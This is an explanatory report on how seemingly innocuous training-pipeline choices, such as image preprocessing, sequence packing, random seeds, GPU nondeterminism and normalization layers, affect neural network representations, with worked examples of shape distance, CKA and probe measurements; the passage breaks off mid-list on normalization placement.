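# How small choices in a training pipeline change what a neural network learns

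## What a training recipe leaves open

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers start with random weights and use a training procedure to adjust them gradually until the network does well on examples. When developers release a model, they usually provide a training recipe, which describes the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the size, the objective (the quantity that training improves), the computing power and the main settings.

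A training recipe is never complete. Data goes through several processing steps between a file on disk and the first layer of a network, and somebody has to decide how each step works. People usually choose for speed, stability or convenience, or accept their software's defaults. These decisions are called pipeline choices, and they may change what the network learns even though nobody makes them for that purpose.

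### Layers, activations and gradient descent

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers each layer produces are called activations, and the activations an input produces at a given layer are the network's representation of that input. A feature is a property of the input itself, such as whether a picture shows a triangle. To test whether a representation holds information about a feature, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the feature from the activations alone.

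Training works by gradient descent. The computer runs a small group of examples, a batch, through the network and computes a loss L, a single number for how wrong the outputs were. Calculus gives the gradient ∇L, which lists how the loss would change if each weight w rose slightly. The computer then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A large training run repeats this update hundreds of thousands of times or more. Apart from a few standard extras, such as a penalty on large weights, only the loss on the current batch changes the weights, and that loss is computed on the preprocessed examples. So changing how the pipeline prepares or groups examples changes the gradients. We need experiments to tell whether the difference lasts to the end of training.

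### The route of an image

Researchers have used ResNet-50, an image classifier, as a standard test model for a decade. It is usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

A decoder first turns the compressed file into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. For one set of trained weights, PyTorch's *resnet50* page, the documentation for a widely used copy of the network, specifies resizing the image to 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation (each new pixel is a weighted average of nearby old ones) and then cutting out the central 224 by 224. The code then rescales every value to lie between 0 and 1, subtracts a fixed mean (0.485 for red) and divides by a fixed standard deviation (0.229 for red). Red values of 0 and 255 therefore enter the network as −2.12 and 2.25.

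Those are the steps for using a finished network. During training, most pipelines also augment the images by randomly cropping them, mirroring them left to right, or shifting their colors, so the network rarely gets exactly the same grid twice. Someone chooses the distortions and their strength. The data loader then shuffles the images and groups them into batches, often of whatever size fits in memory. Most architectures also rescale the activations between layers, which is called normalization and can be done in several ways.

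PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* page warns that "there is no standard way" to prepare an image, that the right steps can differ even between versions of the weights for one model, and that the wrong ones can lower accuracy. For example, PyTorch distributes two sets of weights for ResNet-50, each with 25.6 million parameters. The older set, trained with a simple recipe, classifies 76.13% of ImageNet test images correctly. The newer set reaches 80.858%, with images resized to 232 pixels instead of 256. Both sets fit the description "a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet", so that description doesn't specify which training recipe was used. The two recipes differ in more than one choice, so the scores don't show the effect of any single choice.

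### The route of a sentence

Training on text requires a tokenizer, a program that splits the text into tokens (whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary) and replaces each with a number. The designer decides how large the vocabulary is, how to split text that falls outside it, and how to handle digits. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide from the company that trained the small language model SmolLM3, most modern tokenizers split 123 into three digits, while Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer has a separate token for every number from 1 to 999.

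The next step is packing, which fits documents of different lengths into the fixed-length sequences that networks train on. Padding short documents with blanks would waste computing time, so the usual pipeline shuffles the documents, joins them with an end marker after each, and cuts the result into equal chunks. Hugging Face found that about 80–90% of files in two common sources, web pages and GitHub code, have fewer than 2,000 tokens, so a chunk of 4,000 typically holds several unrelated texts. In the guide's example, a Python script follows a granola recipe and an article on climate change.

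A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, processes each token by drawing on earlier tokens in the sequence, an operation called attention. A token in the script can therefore draw on the granola recipe unless engineers block it with a document mask. Labs differ on whether to use one. SmolLM3 had the mask on throughout training. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a study of how training text marks its own structure, reports that DeepSeek-V3 packs documents without the mask, and that the released training scripts for the open model Olmo 3 turn it on only for the final stage, which uses very long sequences.

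Hugging Face tested the mask on a one-billion-parameter model and got identical loss curves and the same benchmark scores, except for a small gain on one test. Meta also found little effect in ordinary pretraining, but a real one on very long sequences. These tests measured loss and benchmark scores, which don't measure what the model represents. Some researchers treat packing as a possible confounder. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs with packing turned off, because packing changes which examples share a micro-batch (the part of a batch that the hardware processes at once) and would have made the conditions harder to compare.

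Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue text but does not reliably behave as an assistant. Post-training then uses far less data to teach it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Developers increasingly add stages in between. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the amounts used before post-training for one model family: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of "midtraining" on specialized data, and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to extend the length of text the model can handle. Each of the four stages has its own data mix, order and packing, so developers can make the same pipeline choice differently in each one.

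### Why equal accuracy does not settle what a network learned

Two networks can have the same test score without having learned the same thing. For example, a network with two layers and no nonlinear function turns an input x into a hidden representation h = W₁x and then an output W₂W₁x. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the hidden representation becomes Qh, but the output is the same for every input because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

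Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full set of weights that solve a task. Hidden representations can vary so much within this set that, for a task of placing items in a hierarchy, they could choose weights whose representations trace the outline of an elephant while the network still gives every answer correctly. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not remove this freedom. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights removes most of it and forces the representation to reflect the task. Real training may favor robust solutions, but the algebra does not determine which solutions gradient descent will find.

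Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied that second question experimentally. They built an artificial image set, Trifeature, in which every picture shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colors. In one experiment, they paired each shape with a single color, so that, for example, every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange. A network could then predict the label perfectly from either shape or color. After training the network, they used probes to see which of the two features it had kept.

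When two features both predicted every label, the trained network always relied more on one than the other. When the two were shape and color, a probe could read color almost perfectly from the network and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than it had been before training. When the two were shape and texture, the network favored shape. The order of preference (color, then shape, then texture) was the same in two quite different architectures, and it matched how easily each feature could be read from an untrained network with random weights.

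A second experiment tested whether a network would favor an easy feature over a more reliable hard one. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. One half of the string carried the easy feature, which a single layer can compute, and the other half carried the hard one, which requires combining several inputs nonlinearly. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. This was a tiny network with 256 training examples, and having so little data puts a hard feature at a disadvantage, so large models may start to favor the hard feature at a different gap in reliability.

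In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs, with enough data to get both right on new inputs. In one such network, described in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature still accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one for only about 5%. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The order of training, which is a pipeline choice, therefore changed the representation without changing test accuracy, a simple case of path dependence.

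How easily a network can extract a feature also depends on how the input looks. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this ease "availability" and distinguish it from "predictivity", which is how reliably a feature indicates the label. They trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors both gave clues to the label. When they enlarged the circle to make it four times as available, the network relied on it even where the square predicted the label better. They did not test preprocessing, but cropping out background changes how much of the picture each object fills, so it could plausibly change which features a network relies on.

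### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Something other than the held-out score then determines which model it returns.

The paper's simplest example uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. The model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second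 predicts under 5%. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on the starting guess for D, which somebody probably chose without much thought.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, changing only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the images but only 0.3 on brightened ones, so the spread depends a good deal on the kind of image tested. A model's accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor guide to its accuracy on the corrupted ones.

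Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. A classifier can learn, for example, to look for the ink that doctors have drawn around skin lesions they suspect. Every model trained on such data should fail in roughly the same way, whereas underspecification appears as disagreement between models that should be interchangeable. D'Amour and colleagues trace that disagreement to "choices that are made for convenience", such as how to set the initial weights.

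Some researchers hope that better tests and added constraints can narrow the range of models a recipe allows. Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Multiplicity Should Be Exposed, Not Eliminated*, doubt that this can ever fully work, since a new constraint only deals with failures that somebody has already noticed. In experiments on small image datasets, they stopped training at matched accuracy and compared runs that differed only in seed. With larger batches or lower learning rates, the runs ended up with more similar representations and predictions, so the outcome depended less on the seed.

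### What counts as innocuous, and what counts as alignment-relevant

This report calls a pipeline choice innocuous if nobody made it to alter the model's behavior and it barely changes the headline score. Document masking on short sequences meets both conditions. PyTorch's newer ResNet-50 recipe does not, because it was designed to raise the score and raised it by almost five points. The label describes only how a choice looks to the person making it, so an innocuous choice may still affect the model's representations, or behavior that the headline score doesn't measure.

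Some of that behavior is alignment-relevant, meaning that it affects whether a model acts as its developers intend. For a language model, this includes which requests it refuses and how far it carries a lesson from narrow training into unrelated situations. The worst known form of such carryover is emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behavior. Another alignment-relevant behavior is reliance on stereotypes, which D'Amour and colleagues measured in 100 versions of the language model BERT. The versions were trained to judge how similar two sentences are, and again differed only in their seeds. They all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the task, but the correlation between each version's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

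## How changes in a representation are measured

To show that a pipeline choice changed what a network learned, researchers need to measure how much two representations differ. They also need to know how much the representations would have differed if only the random seed had changed.

### Why neurons do not match up between networks

Comparing two networks' activations neuron by neuron on the same inputs doesn't reliably measure how much their representations differ, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. If we swap two neurons in a layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, the network gives exactly the same outputs, but a neuron-by-neuron comparison would show a large difference. Training starts from random weights, and nothing makes the numbering match between two runs.

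Researchers can instead search for the best one-to-one pairing of neurons between two networks. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla did this in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (2025) for image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average correlation between paired neurons ranged from 0.23 to 0.79, depending on the layer. When they first applied a random rotation to one network's activations, which mixes its neurons, the range fell to 0.14–0.74. So individual neurons correspond to some extent in convolutional networks such as ResNet. Vision transformers showed no comparable correspondence.

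Kapoor and colleagues got better matches when they allowed any rotation of one network's activations instead of only a reordering. Allowing any linear map, including stretches, improved the match only a little further. Most of the mismatch between networks trained from two seeds is therefore a difference in orientation, which a sensible measure should ignore.

### Shape distance

We can picture each input as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so that a set of inputs forms a cloud of points. Shape distance measures how closely two networks' clouds match when we lay one over the other as well as we can. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, define a whole family of such distances. The version in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* by He, Williams and Harvey (2026) starts from two tables of activations, X and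 Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron. If one network has fewer neurons, we can fill its table out with columns of zeros. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Center each table by subtracting the mean of every column, which discounts shifts.
2. Divide each table by its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which discounts overall size.
3. Find the rotation or reflection that gives the greatest overlap between the clouds. This needs no trial and error, because the greatest overlap equals σ₁ + σ₂ + …, the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Each singular value measures how strongly the two clouds vary together along one matched pair of directions.
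4. Take the arccosine of that sum: d(X, Y) = arccos(σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

The result is an angle in radians, from 0 for identical shapes up to π/2, or about 1.57.

For example, suppose there are four inputs, each with two features that can be positive or negative. Network A has two neurons and places the inputs at (±1, ±1), the corners of a square. Network B places them at (±2, ±1), the corners of a rectangle. Both sets of points are already centered. The squared norms are 4 × (1 + 1) = 8 for A and 4 × (4 + 1) = 20 for B. Before scaling, XᵀY has 8 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values are 8 and 4. Scaling divides both by √8 × √20 ≈ 12.65, so their sum becomes 12/12.65 ≈ 0.949. The arccosine of that is about 0.32 radians, or 18 degrees.

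### Centered kernel alignment

Many studies use an older measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. To compute CKA, we list how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs and then compare the two lists, so we don't need to match neurons. In network A, the activations for two inputs that differ in one feature have a dot product of 0, whichever feature it is. In network B, the dot product is 3 if the inputs share only the first feature and −3 if they share only the second, so the first feature affects similarity more in B.

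For centered tables, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the same norm as before. In the example, the numerator is 8² + 4² = 80. The denominator is √(4² + 4²) × √(16² + 4²) ≈ 5.66 × 16.49 ≈ 93.3. Linear CKA is therefore about 0.86, where 1 means that the two similarity lists match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

CKA, like shape distance, is unaffected by shifts, rotations, reflections and overall scaling. Both measures are affected by a stretch along one axis, which is the only difference between A and B. Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons why a measure should be sensitive to such a stretch, even though the next layer can easily undo it. First, a measure that was unaffected by every invertible linear map would give the same score to any two representations with at least as many independent directions as there are inputs, however different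 they were. Second, stretching affects training, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most.

CKA does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which guarantees that if network 1 is close to network 2 and network 2 is close to network 3, then networks 1 and 3 cannot be far apart. Williams and colleagues point out that clustering methods rely on this guarantee, which matters when a study compares hundreds of runs. Some studies use angular CKA, the arccosine of CKA, which does satisfy the inequality.

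### How these measures can mislead

CKA can fall sharply because of a few unusual inputs. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a trained network's activations for 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In a copy of these activations, they moved all the points of one category farther from the rest, without crossing the boundaries between categories. CKA between the original and the copy fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving one of the 10,000 points far enough also made CKA fall drastically, because a very distant point dominates the norms in the formula. Shape distance also divides by a norm, so it has the same weakness.

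Davari and colleagues also trained a network to change the CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They made a grid of those values form a picture of a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. Ordinary training would not produce such pictures, and Davari and colleagues say that the problems they describe may never arise in many applications. But they also cite a case that arose naturally, in which a few dominant inputs produced the high similarity that earlier researchers had found between the later layers of large networks.

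High CKA values can also be misleading. In the same study, the early layers of a trained network and an untrained one had fairly high CKA, even though their filters looked completely different and probes performed better on the trained features.

CKA can show a difference between two representations that contain the same information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplicated features as one thing that changes CKA. If network A had four identical copies of its first neuron, its cloud would have exactly the same shape as B's, so duplication alone could account for the 0.32 radians between them.

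The number of inputs can also affect the measured distance between representations. Williams and colleagues found that one common form of shape distance was still rising with the number of images when they used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so a distance computed from 500 images is not comparable with one computed from 10,000.

### Probes, stitching and behavior

A probe tests for one chosen piece of information, while shape distance and CKA summarize a whole layer in a single number. In the example above, a linear probe can read both features perfectly from A and from B.

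Probes also have limits. A linear probe cannot detect from A's activations whether an input's two features have the same sign, even though the activations contain this information. The same-sign inputs lie at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates those corners from the other two. A powerful probe may learn the task itself, and can then succeed even on activations from a random network. A probe's success shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it.

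Which of two changes looks larger can depend on the measure. Suppose one feature accounts for 95% of the variance in network C's representation and another for 5%, and network D is the same except that it has lost the weaker feature. The variance in Lampinen and colleagues' network was split similarly unevenly between the easy and hard features.

| Networks compared | Shape distance (radians) | Linear CKA | Linear probes |
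| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, and A with its neurons swapped | 0 | 1 | Read both features in both networks |
| A and B | 0.32 | 0.86 | Read both features in both networks |
| C and D | 0.23 | 0.999 | Cannot read the weaker feature in D |

Shape distance and CKA are both more affected by the harmless stretch than by the loss of the feature. CKA barely changes when the feature is lost, because it squares the singular values and so gives even more weight to the directions with the most variance.

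Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, test whether one network can use another's representation. They connect the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another through a simple layer, train only that connecting layer, and measure how much the error rises. For networks that differed only in their seeds, the error rose by at most 3 percentage points, even where CKA rated the representations as far apart. The error was much higher when the early layers came from an untrained network, so the connecting layer alone does not explain the small rise. Stitching tests only what the chosen task needs, so two networks could pass a stitching test on image labels and still differ in features that matter for something else.

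Behavioral tests look only at outputs. The simplest compares accuracy, but two models can both score 70% while getting different questions wrong. Cohen's κ measures agreement on individual answers, with a correction for chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. If c is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means the models agree on 62.5% of questions.

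A representation can change without affecting behavior if later layers compensate for the change or do not use what changed. Even a small change in the representation can greatly alter behavior if it falls along a low-variance direction that the output depends on. A study that measures only the representation or only behavior therefore cannot rule out a change in the other.

### How much models differ when only the seed changes

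Any two training runs differ to some degree on all of these measures, so a raw number such as 0.32 radians means little by itself. The natural baseline is the difference between runs that share every setting except the seed, which He and colleagues use to judge the effects of data augmentation. The baseline has to be measured at the same layer as the effect, because Kapoor and colleagues found that networks with different seeds match less well in deeper layers than in the earliest ones.

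*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed public evidence for language models. It extended Pythia, an open family of models trained on about 300 billion tokens of English text, by adding 45 training runs to five existing ones. This gave ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed set both the initial weights and the shuffling of documents. The software shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so each seed also produced different sequences. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the initial weights from the effect of the data's order and packing.

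Models trained from different seeds had mostly consistent benchmark accuracy and probe results. The probes tested for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, sentiment and topic, and became accurate at about the same point in training for every seed. This shows that the models held similar information, but not that they arranged it in the same way.

Individual answers were much less consistent than accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's multiple-choice answers with those of the same-sized model trained from seed 0. Agreement peaked at a κ of about 0.7 early in training, possibly because all the models began with the same wrong default answers, then settled at about 0.5. Models this small get many questions wrong, so some of the disagreement may come from guessing. Scores on gender-bias tests also varied a lot, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect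 that the tests are unreliable, which is another reason to repeat a measurement before attributing an effect to a pipeline choice.

Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, were outliers. Their loss spiked during training, and they finished with unusually low accuracy. Summary statistics of their weights differed from those of the other runs long before their accuracy dropped. However, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably from such statistics, so the method would have saved little computing time. Anyone who trained a single model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier, and might have blamed whatever setting they had just changed.

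### The butterfly effect

A new seed changes thousands or billions of initial weights at once. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) asked how small a change can produce a different network. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, copied it at a chosen point in training, altered the copy slightly, and trained both on the same batches with the same augmentation. They also eliminated hardware randomness, so the alteration was the only source of difference.

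Kwok and colleagues compared the two finished networks by averaging their weights in varying proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture. If the loss rises between the two networks, a "barrier" separates them, which means training has led them to distinct solutions. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, produced a barrier.

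Two results suggest that the networks had learned somewhat different functions, rather than the same function with the neurons in a different order. Reordering the neurons to match did not lower the barriers, and angular CKA showed larger differences after earlier and larger alterations. Using a wider, shallower network and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start of training made runs more stable, but even together these changes did not remove the effect.

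Fine-tuning a pretrained network is generally far more stable than training from random weights, but longer pretraining does not always make it more stable. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT on two language-inference tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They found a similar pattern when fine-tuning OLMo, a larger language model, on math problems. So fine-tuning experiments need several seeds too, even when every run starts from the same base model.

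### Why fixing the seed does not fix the run

Two runs with the same seed, code and data can still diverge because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order can still change the last few.

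Most training is done on graphics processing units (GPUs), which split long sums among many small processors and then combine the partial results. *Mojo* (2026), a paper on software for financial AI, lists several ways the order of addition can vary. In "atomic" addition, each processor adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on timing. Software libraries also have several routines for the same operation. Which routine runs depends partly on the batch size and the state of the device, and may change with a new version of the library.

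How often a repeated computation gives a different result depends on the operation and the hardware. Matrix multiplication usually repeats exactly on a single device, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but different generations of GPU may use different routines and round differently. Engineers can force a fixed order of operations, but this often makes the computation much slower. *Verde* (2025) describes a software library that fixes the order across different hardware.

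Rounding differences between GPUs are tiny, but they can begin at the first step, when training is most sensitive to small changes. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing even one bit of the initial weights leads to a very different trained model. Two runs with the same seed on different GPUs may therefore differ about as much as two runs with different seeds.

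### A test for any claimed effect

Suppose a researcher trains two networks from the same seed, one with a new way of resizing images and one without, and finds that their representations differ. The new method changes the first gradient, and changing one initial weight is enough to make two runs diverge. The difference could therefore be one that any tiny disturbance would cause, rather than an effect specific to resizing.

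A convincing experiment changes one factor, trains networks from several seeds under each condition, and shows a larger difference between conditions than different seeds alone would produce. For representations, this means comparing the average shape distance between runs from different conditions with the average between runs from the same condition.

The calculation is simpler for test scores. When D'Amour and colleagues tested ResNet-50 models on pixelated images, the standard deviation across seeds was 2.4 percentage points. With one seed per condition, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 2.4 × √2 ≈ 3.4 points, so a three-point improvement from a new pipeline choice could easily be luck. With ten seeds per condition and the same spread, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of 2.4 × √(2/10) ≈ 1.1 points, and a three-point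 improvement would be unlikely to arise by chance.

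## Normalization layers

Normalization layers keep a network's activations in a range where gradient descent works well, which makes training faster and more stable. Rescaling raw pixels uses a mean and standard deviation fixed in advance, but a normalization layer computes its statistics from the activations it rescales. One unusual activation can therefore change the rescaled values of all the others.

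### What each layer averages over

Batch normalization compares examples with each other. It takes one channel (the output of one feature detector) and computes

y = γ(x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here x is the channel's activation for one example, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that channel over the batch. Convolutional image classifiers also compute these over every position in the image. The constant ε only prevents division by zero. Training adjusts the scale γ and shift β along with the other weights.

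Suppose a channel has the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 for four images, with γ = 1 and β = 0. The mean is 3, so the third image gets a normalized value of 0. If an image with a value of 2 replaces the fourth, the mean falls to 2 and the standard deviation to about 0.71. The third image now gets 1.41, although it has not changed. This dependence on the rest of the batch normally ends after training, when the network uses averages saved from training and batch normalization becomes a fixed rescaling.

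LayerNorm uses the same formula but takes the mean and variance over all the coordinates of a single vector, which in a language model is the vector for one token. Other examples play no part. RMSNorm, which Llama and many other recent language models use, also works on one token's vector, but it leaves out the mean and the shift:

yᵢ = γᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

The denominator is the root mean square, or RMS, of the d coordinates. If every γ is 1, RMSNorm leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged because its RMS is 1. The vector (1, 1, 1, 100) has an RMS of about 50, so it becomes (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2). The first three coordinates are the same in both input vectors, but they come out about fifty times smaller in the second.

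LayerNorm can shrink the differences between coordinates. For example, it turns (1, 2, 3, 100) into about (−0.60, −0.58, −0.55, 1.73), so the step from one small coordinate to the next shrinks from 1 to about 0.02.

### Batch normalization and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained image classifiers with and without batch normalization and attacked both with such inputs. Their attack changed each image in 20 small steps along the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeping the total change below a limit.

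On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, batch normalization raised accuracy on unaltered images from 92.6% to 94.5% but lowered it on images with random noise from 83.6% to 78.1%. It also lowered accuracy from 27.1% to 10% under an attack that limited the change to each pixel, and from 22.0% to 1.6% under one that limited the overall size of the change. These are averages over five seeds with standard errors of about one point or less, so variation between seeds alone cannot explain the drops of 17 and 20 points under attack.

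The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the per-pixel attack fell from 52.9% to 35.7%. Batch normalization lets developers train deeper networks at higher learning rates, but neither the added depth nor the higher rates restored the lost robustness. Galloway and colleagues also tested four pairs of ready-made ImageNet networks. Under attack, the versions with batch normalization had the right label among their top five guesses 8.5 to 11 percentage points less often. On random noise, however, three of the four batch-normalized versions did better, so the noise result did not hold on ImageNet.

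Galloway and colleagues suggest that normalization discards useful information. It forces every channel to the same mean and variance at the start of training, and it makes each example's representation depend on the other examples in its batch. They also tested 19 common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images. Batch normalization hurt performance most on the noise corruptions, which destroy fine texture. It made little difference on many others, and in one architecture it helped with changes in contrast and with snow. They take this as evidence that batch normalization makes networks rely more on texture and less on shape. The evidence is indirect, since the corruptions differ in more than how much texture they preserve.

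*Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026) cites several later studies with similar findings. In one of them, first released in 2020, Benz, Zhang and Kweon attribute the vulnerability to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. A network that relies on them can score well on ordinary test images and still be easy to fool.

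### Batch normalization and memorization

Doan and colleagues tested whether batch normalization makes a network more likely to memorize odd training examples. They compared five convolutional architectures with and without batch normalization on four small image datasets, and ran each memorization test five times.

In the main test, Doan and colleagues gave between 5% and 30% of the training images a random wrong label. A network can only reproduce these labels by memorizing them, because no general rule connects them to the images. Networks with batch normalization reproduced more of the wrong labels on every dataset and at every percentage. For ResNet-50 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, removing batch normalization cut accuracy on the wrong labels by between 3% and 29%, with larger drops when more labels were wrong. In a second version, they instead mixed in images from another dataset.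 Networks with batch normalization fitted these images perfectly, while those without it fell about 3% short.

Faster training alone would also increase memorization by any given epoch, so Doan and colleagues compared checkpoints matched by training steps, test loss or accuracy. They still found more memorization with batch normalization. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, the networks without batch normalization did worse on the wrong labels in 18 of 20 cases. The two exceptions suggest that optimization settings matter too.

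Their leave-one-out test measures how much training on an example changes the network's answer to that same example. Retraining once for every image would take too much computation, so they trained a modest number of networks on random subsets. For each mislabeled image, they then compared the predictions of networks trained on it with those of networks trained without it. The influence scores clustered tightly at high values with batch normalization and were more spread out without it.

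Memorization also puts privacy at risk, because an attacker may be able to tell whether a particular image was in the training data. Doan and colleagues ran LiRA, a standard attack of this kind, which trains 32 "shadow" networks of the same design to measure how a network behaves on images it was and wasn't trained on. They scored the attack by its AUC, which is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect attack.

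| Training data (CIFAR-10) | Increase in attack AUC with batch normalization |
| --- | --- |
| No added outliers | At least 1 point |
| 1% images from another dataset | At least 3 points |
| 5% images from another dataset | At least 4 points |
| 1% or 5% wrong labels | About 5 points |

The gap remained between networks with the same accuracy on clean data. It is small for ordinary data, so most of the extra risk is on unusual examples.

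### Why outliers get larger updates

Doan and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified network. One channel produces an activation h, and a classifier multiplies it by a coefficient a to get a score. Raising h by 1 raises the score by a. If we put batch normalization between the channel and the classifier, raising h by 1 raises the score by aγ/σ instead (ignoring, for now, h's effect on the batch's mean and variance).

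This slope affects a training step twice. The gradient on the channel's weights is proportional to the slope, so a steeper slope changes the weights more. The resulting change in h is then multiplied by the slope again to give the change in the score. One step therefore moves the score (γ/σ)² times as far as it would in an otherwise identical network without batch normalization.

An outlier also shifts the batch's mean and variance, which partly offsets its own update. If the outlier lies t standard deviations from the mean in a batch of B examples, and its input has little in common with the others, the full factor is roughly

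(γ/σ)² × (1 − (1 + t²)/B)²

With B = 256 and t = 5, the correction factor is about 0.81, so a channel with γ/σ = 2 would fit the outlier about 3.2 times as fast. The factor approaches 1 in very large batches.

γ/σ becomes large because outliers affect γ much more than σ. Once the network fits the ordinary examples, those examples contribute little to the gradient on γ, so the outliers it hasn't yet fitted push γ up. But one example five standard deviations out accounts for only about 10% of the variance in a batch of 256. As γ rises, the network fits the outliers faster, and they keep pushing γ up until it has fitted them.

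The value of γ/σ on its own means little because, as Doan and colleagues point out, doubling the weights that produce h doubles σ but leaves the network's output unchanged. Changing the ratio deliberately is a better test. When they penalized it during training, accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100% to mostly 0%, while accuracy on the correctly labeled examples stayed close to 100%. So a network can keep batch normalization without memorizing the outliers.

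The effect also occurs with normalization layers other than batch normalization. In an appendix, Doan and colleagues tested LayerNorm, GroupNorm and InstanceNorm in ResNets on CIFAR-10, and all three increased memorization compared with no normalization. The researchers also trained a vision transformer on data with 5% wrong labels. It reproduced 99.9% of the wrong CIFAR-10 labels with LayerNorm and 21.2% without it.

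LayerNorm normalizes each example separately, so interactions within a batch cannot fully explain the gap. Some of it may arise because transformers are hard to train without normalization, and a network that fits everything poorly will also fit wrong labels poorly.

### Before, after or around each block

A transformer is a stack of blocks, which alternate between attention blocks and feed-forward blocks. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Each token has a running vector h, called the residual stream, to which every block F adds its output. Designers can put the normalization in several places:

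- Post-norm, the original design: h ← Norm(h + F(h))
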